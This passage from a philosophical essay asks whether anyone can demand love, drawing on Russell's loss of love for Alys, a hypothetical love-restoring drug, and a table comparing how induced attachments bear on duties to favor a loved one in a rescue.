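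In the riverbank case, the stranger has a strong complaint against Paul if Paul drugged Ines to gain priority. The stranger's complaint against Ines depends on what she can appeal to besides the drug's effect. If she has nothing else, it is hard to see how she could justify her choice to the stranger's family.

### Could anyone demand love?

If people could produce love at will, others might seem entitled to demand it. Hartford and Stein, in *Entitled to Love* (2024), discuss the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who realized while cycling that he no longer loved Alys, his wife of seven years. She went on loving him for the next fifty years. We usually excuse Russell by saying that nobody can love at will. Kant thought a duty to love was absurd for this reason. But S. Matthew Liao argues that we have a good deal of control over our emotions, for instance by reflecting on them or changing our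 circumstances, and an effective drug would give us more.

Hartford and Stein imagine a "Drug X" that could have restored Russell's love, and deny that he would have had a duty to take it. If a reader who had never met him fell in love with him through his books, she would have no right to his love, and the invention of Drug X wouldn't give her one. They conclude that lack of control isn't the real reason we have no duty to love.

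But they think that Alys, unlike the reader, could justifiably feel hurt and even angry. This would be true even if Russell had hidden his loss of love, treated her well for the rest of his life, and revealed it only in a secret journal. If he refused even to try Drug X, she could fairly resent how little he cared, although he would have had no duty to take it.

Others think that love can sometimes be a duty. Savulescu and Sandberg suggest that a duty to be faithful, or to do the best for one's children, could support a duty to try to influence one's love. Lord thinks that a man whose partner is six months pregnant is required to love her, given the life they share. He mainly means that the man must care about her, since nobody can be required to have a particular perception of someone. This narrows his disagreement with Hartford and Stein, who distinguish a duty to feel love from the duties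 that come with a loving relationship. They also set aside the case of children, who Liao argues have a right to be loved. A stepfather who can't warm to a small boy probably has more reason to try a safe drug than Russell had, because the boy can't find another parent.

If a shared life justifies partiality, Alys could have expected Russell to rescue her from a river whether or not he ever took Drug X.

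In the table below, A and B have had several good years together, and B and one stranger are in equal danger. On the first day of the attachment, A could usually appeal only to grief, or to the reliance of a child already in A's care, to justify favoring B.

| How A's attachment began | May A favor B? | Must A? | Can B demand it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-induced with consent (the stepfather and the boy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | He chose to win the boy's trust, and the boy relies on him |
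| Induced by the beneficiary (Ines and Paul) | Yes | Only if he has since given her reason to | No, unless he confessed and she freely stayed | Her grief and their life together count, but he can't base a demand on his own wrong |
| Induced by a third party (Nora and Sam) | Yes | Yes | Yes | They have looked after each other for years, and Sam had no part in Edith's wrong |
| Built in and sold (the robot nanny and Jack) | Yes | Probably | Yes, but a buyer who ordered devotion to himself could not | Jack relies on the nanny and didn't order it, and the payment adds nothing |
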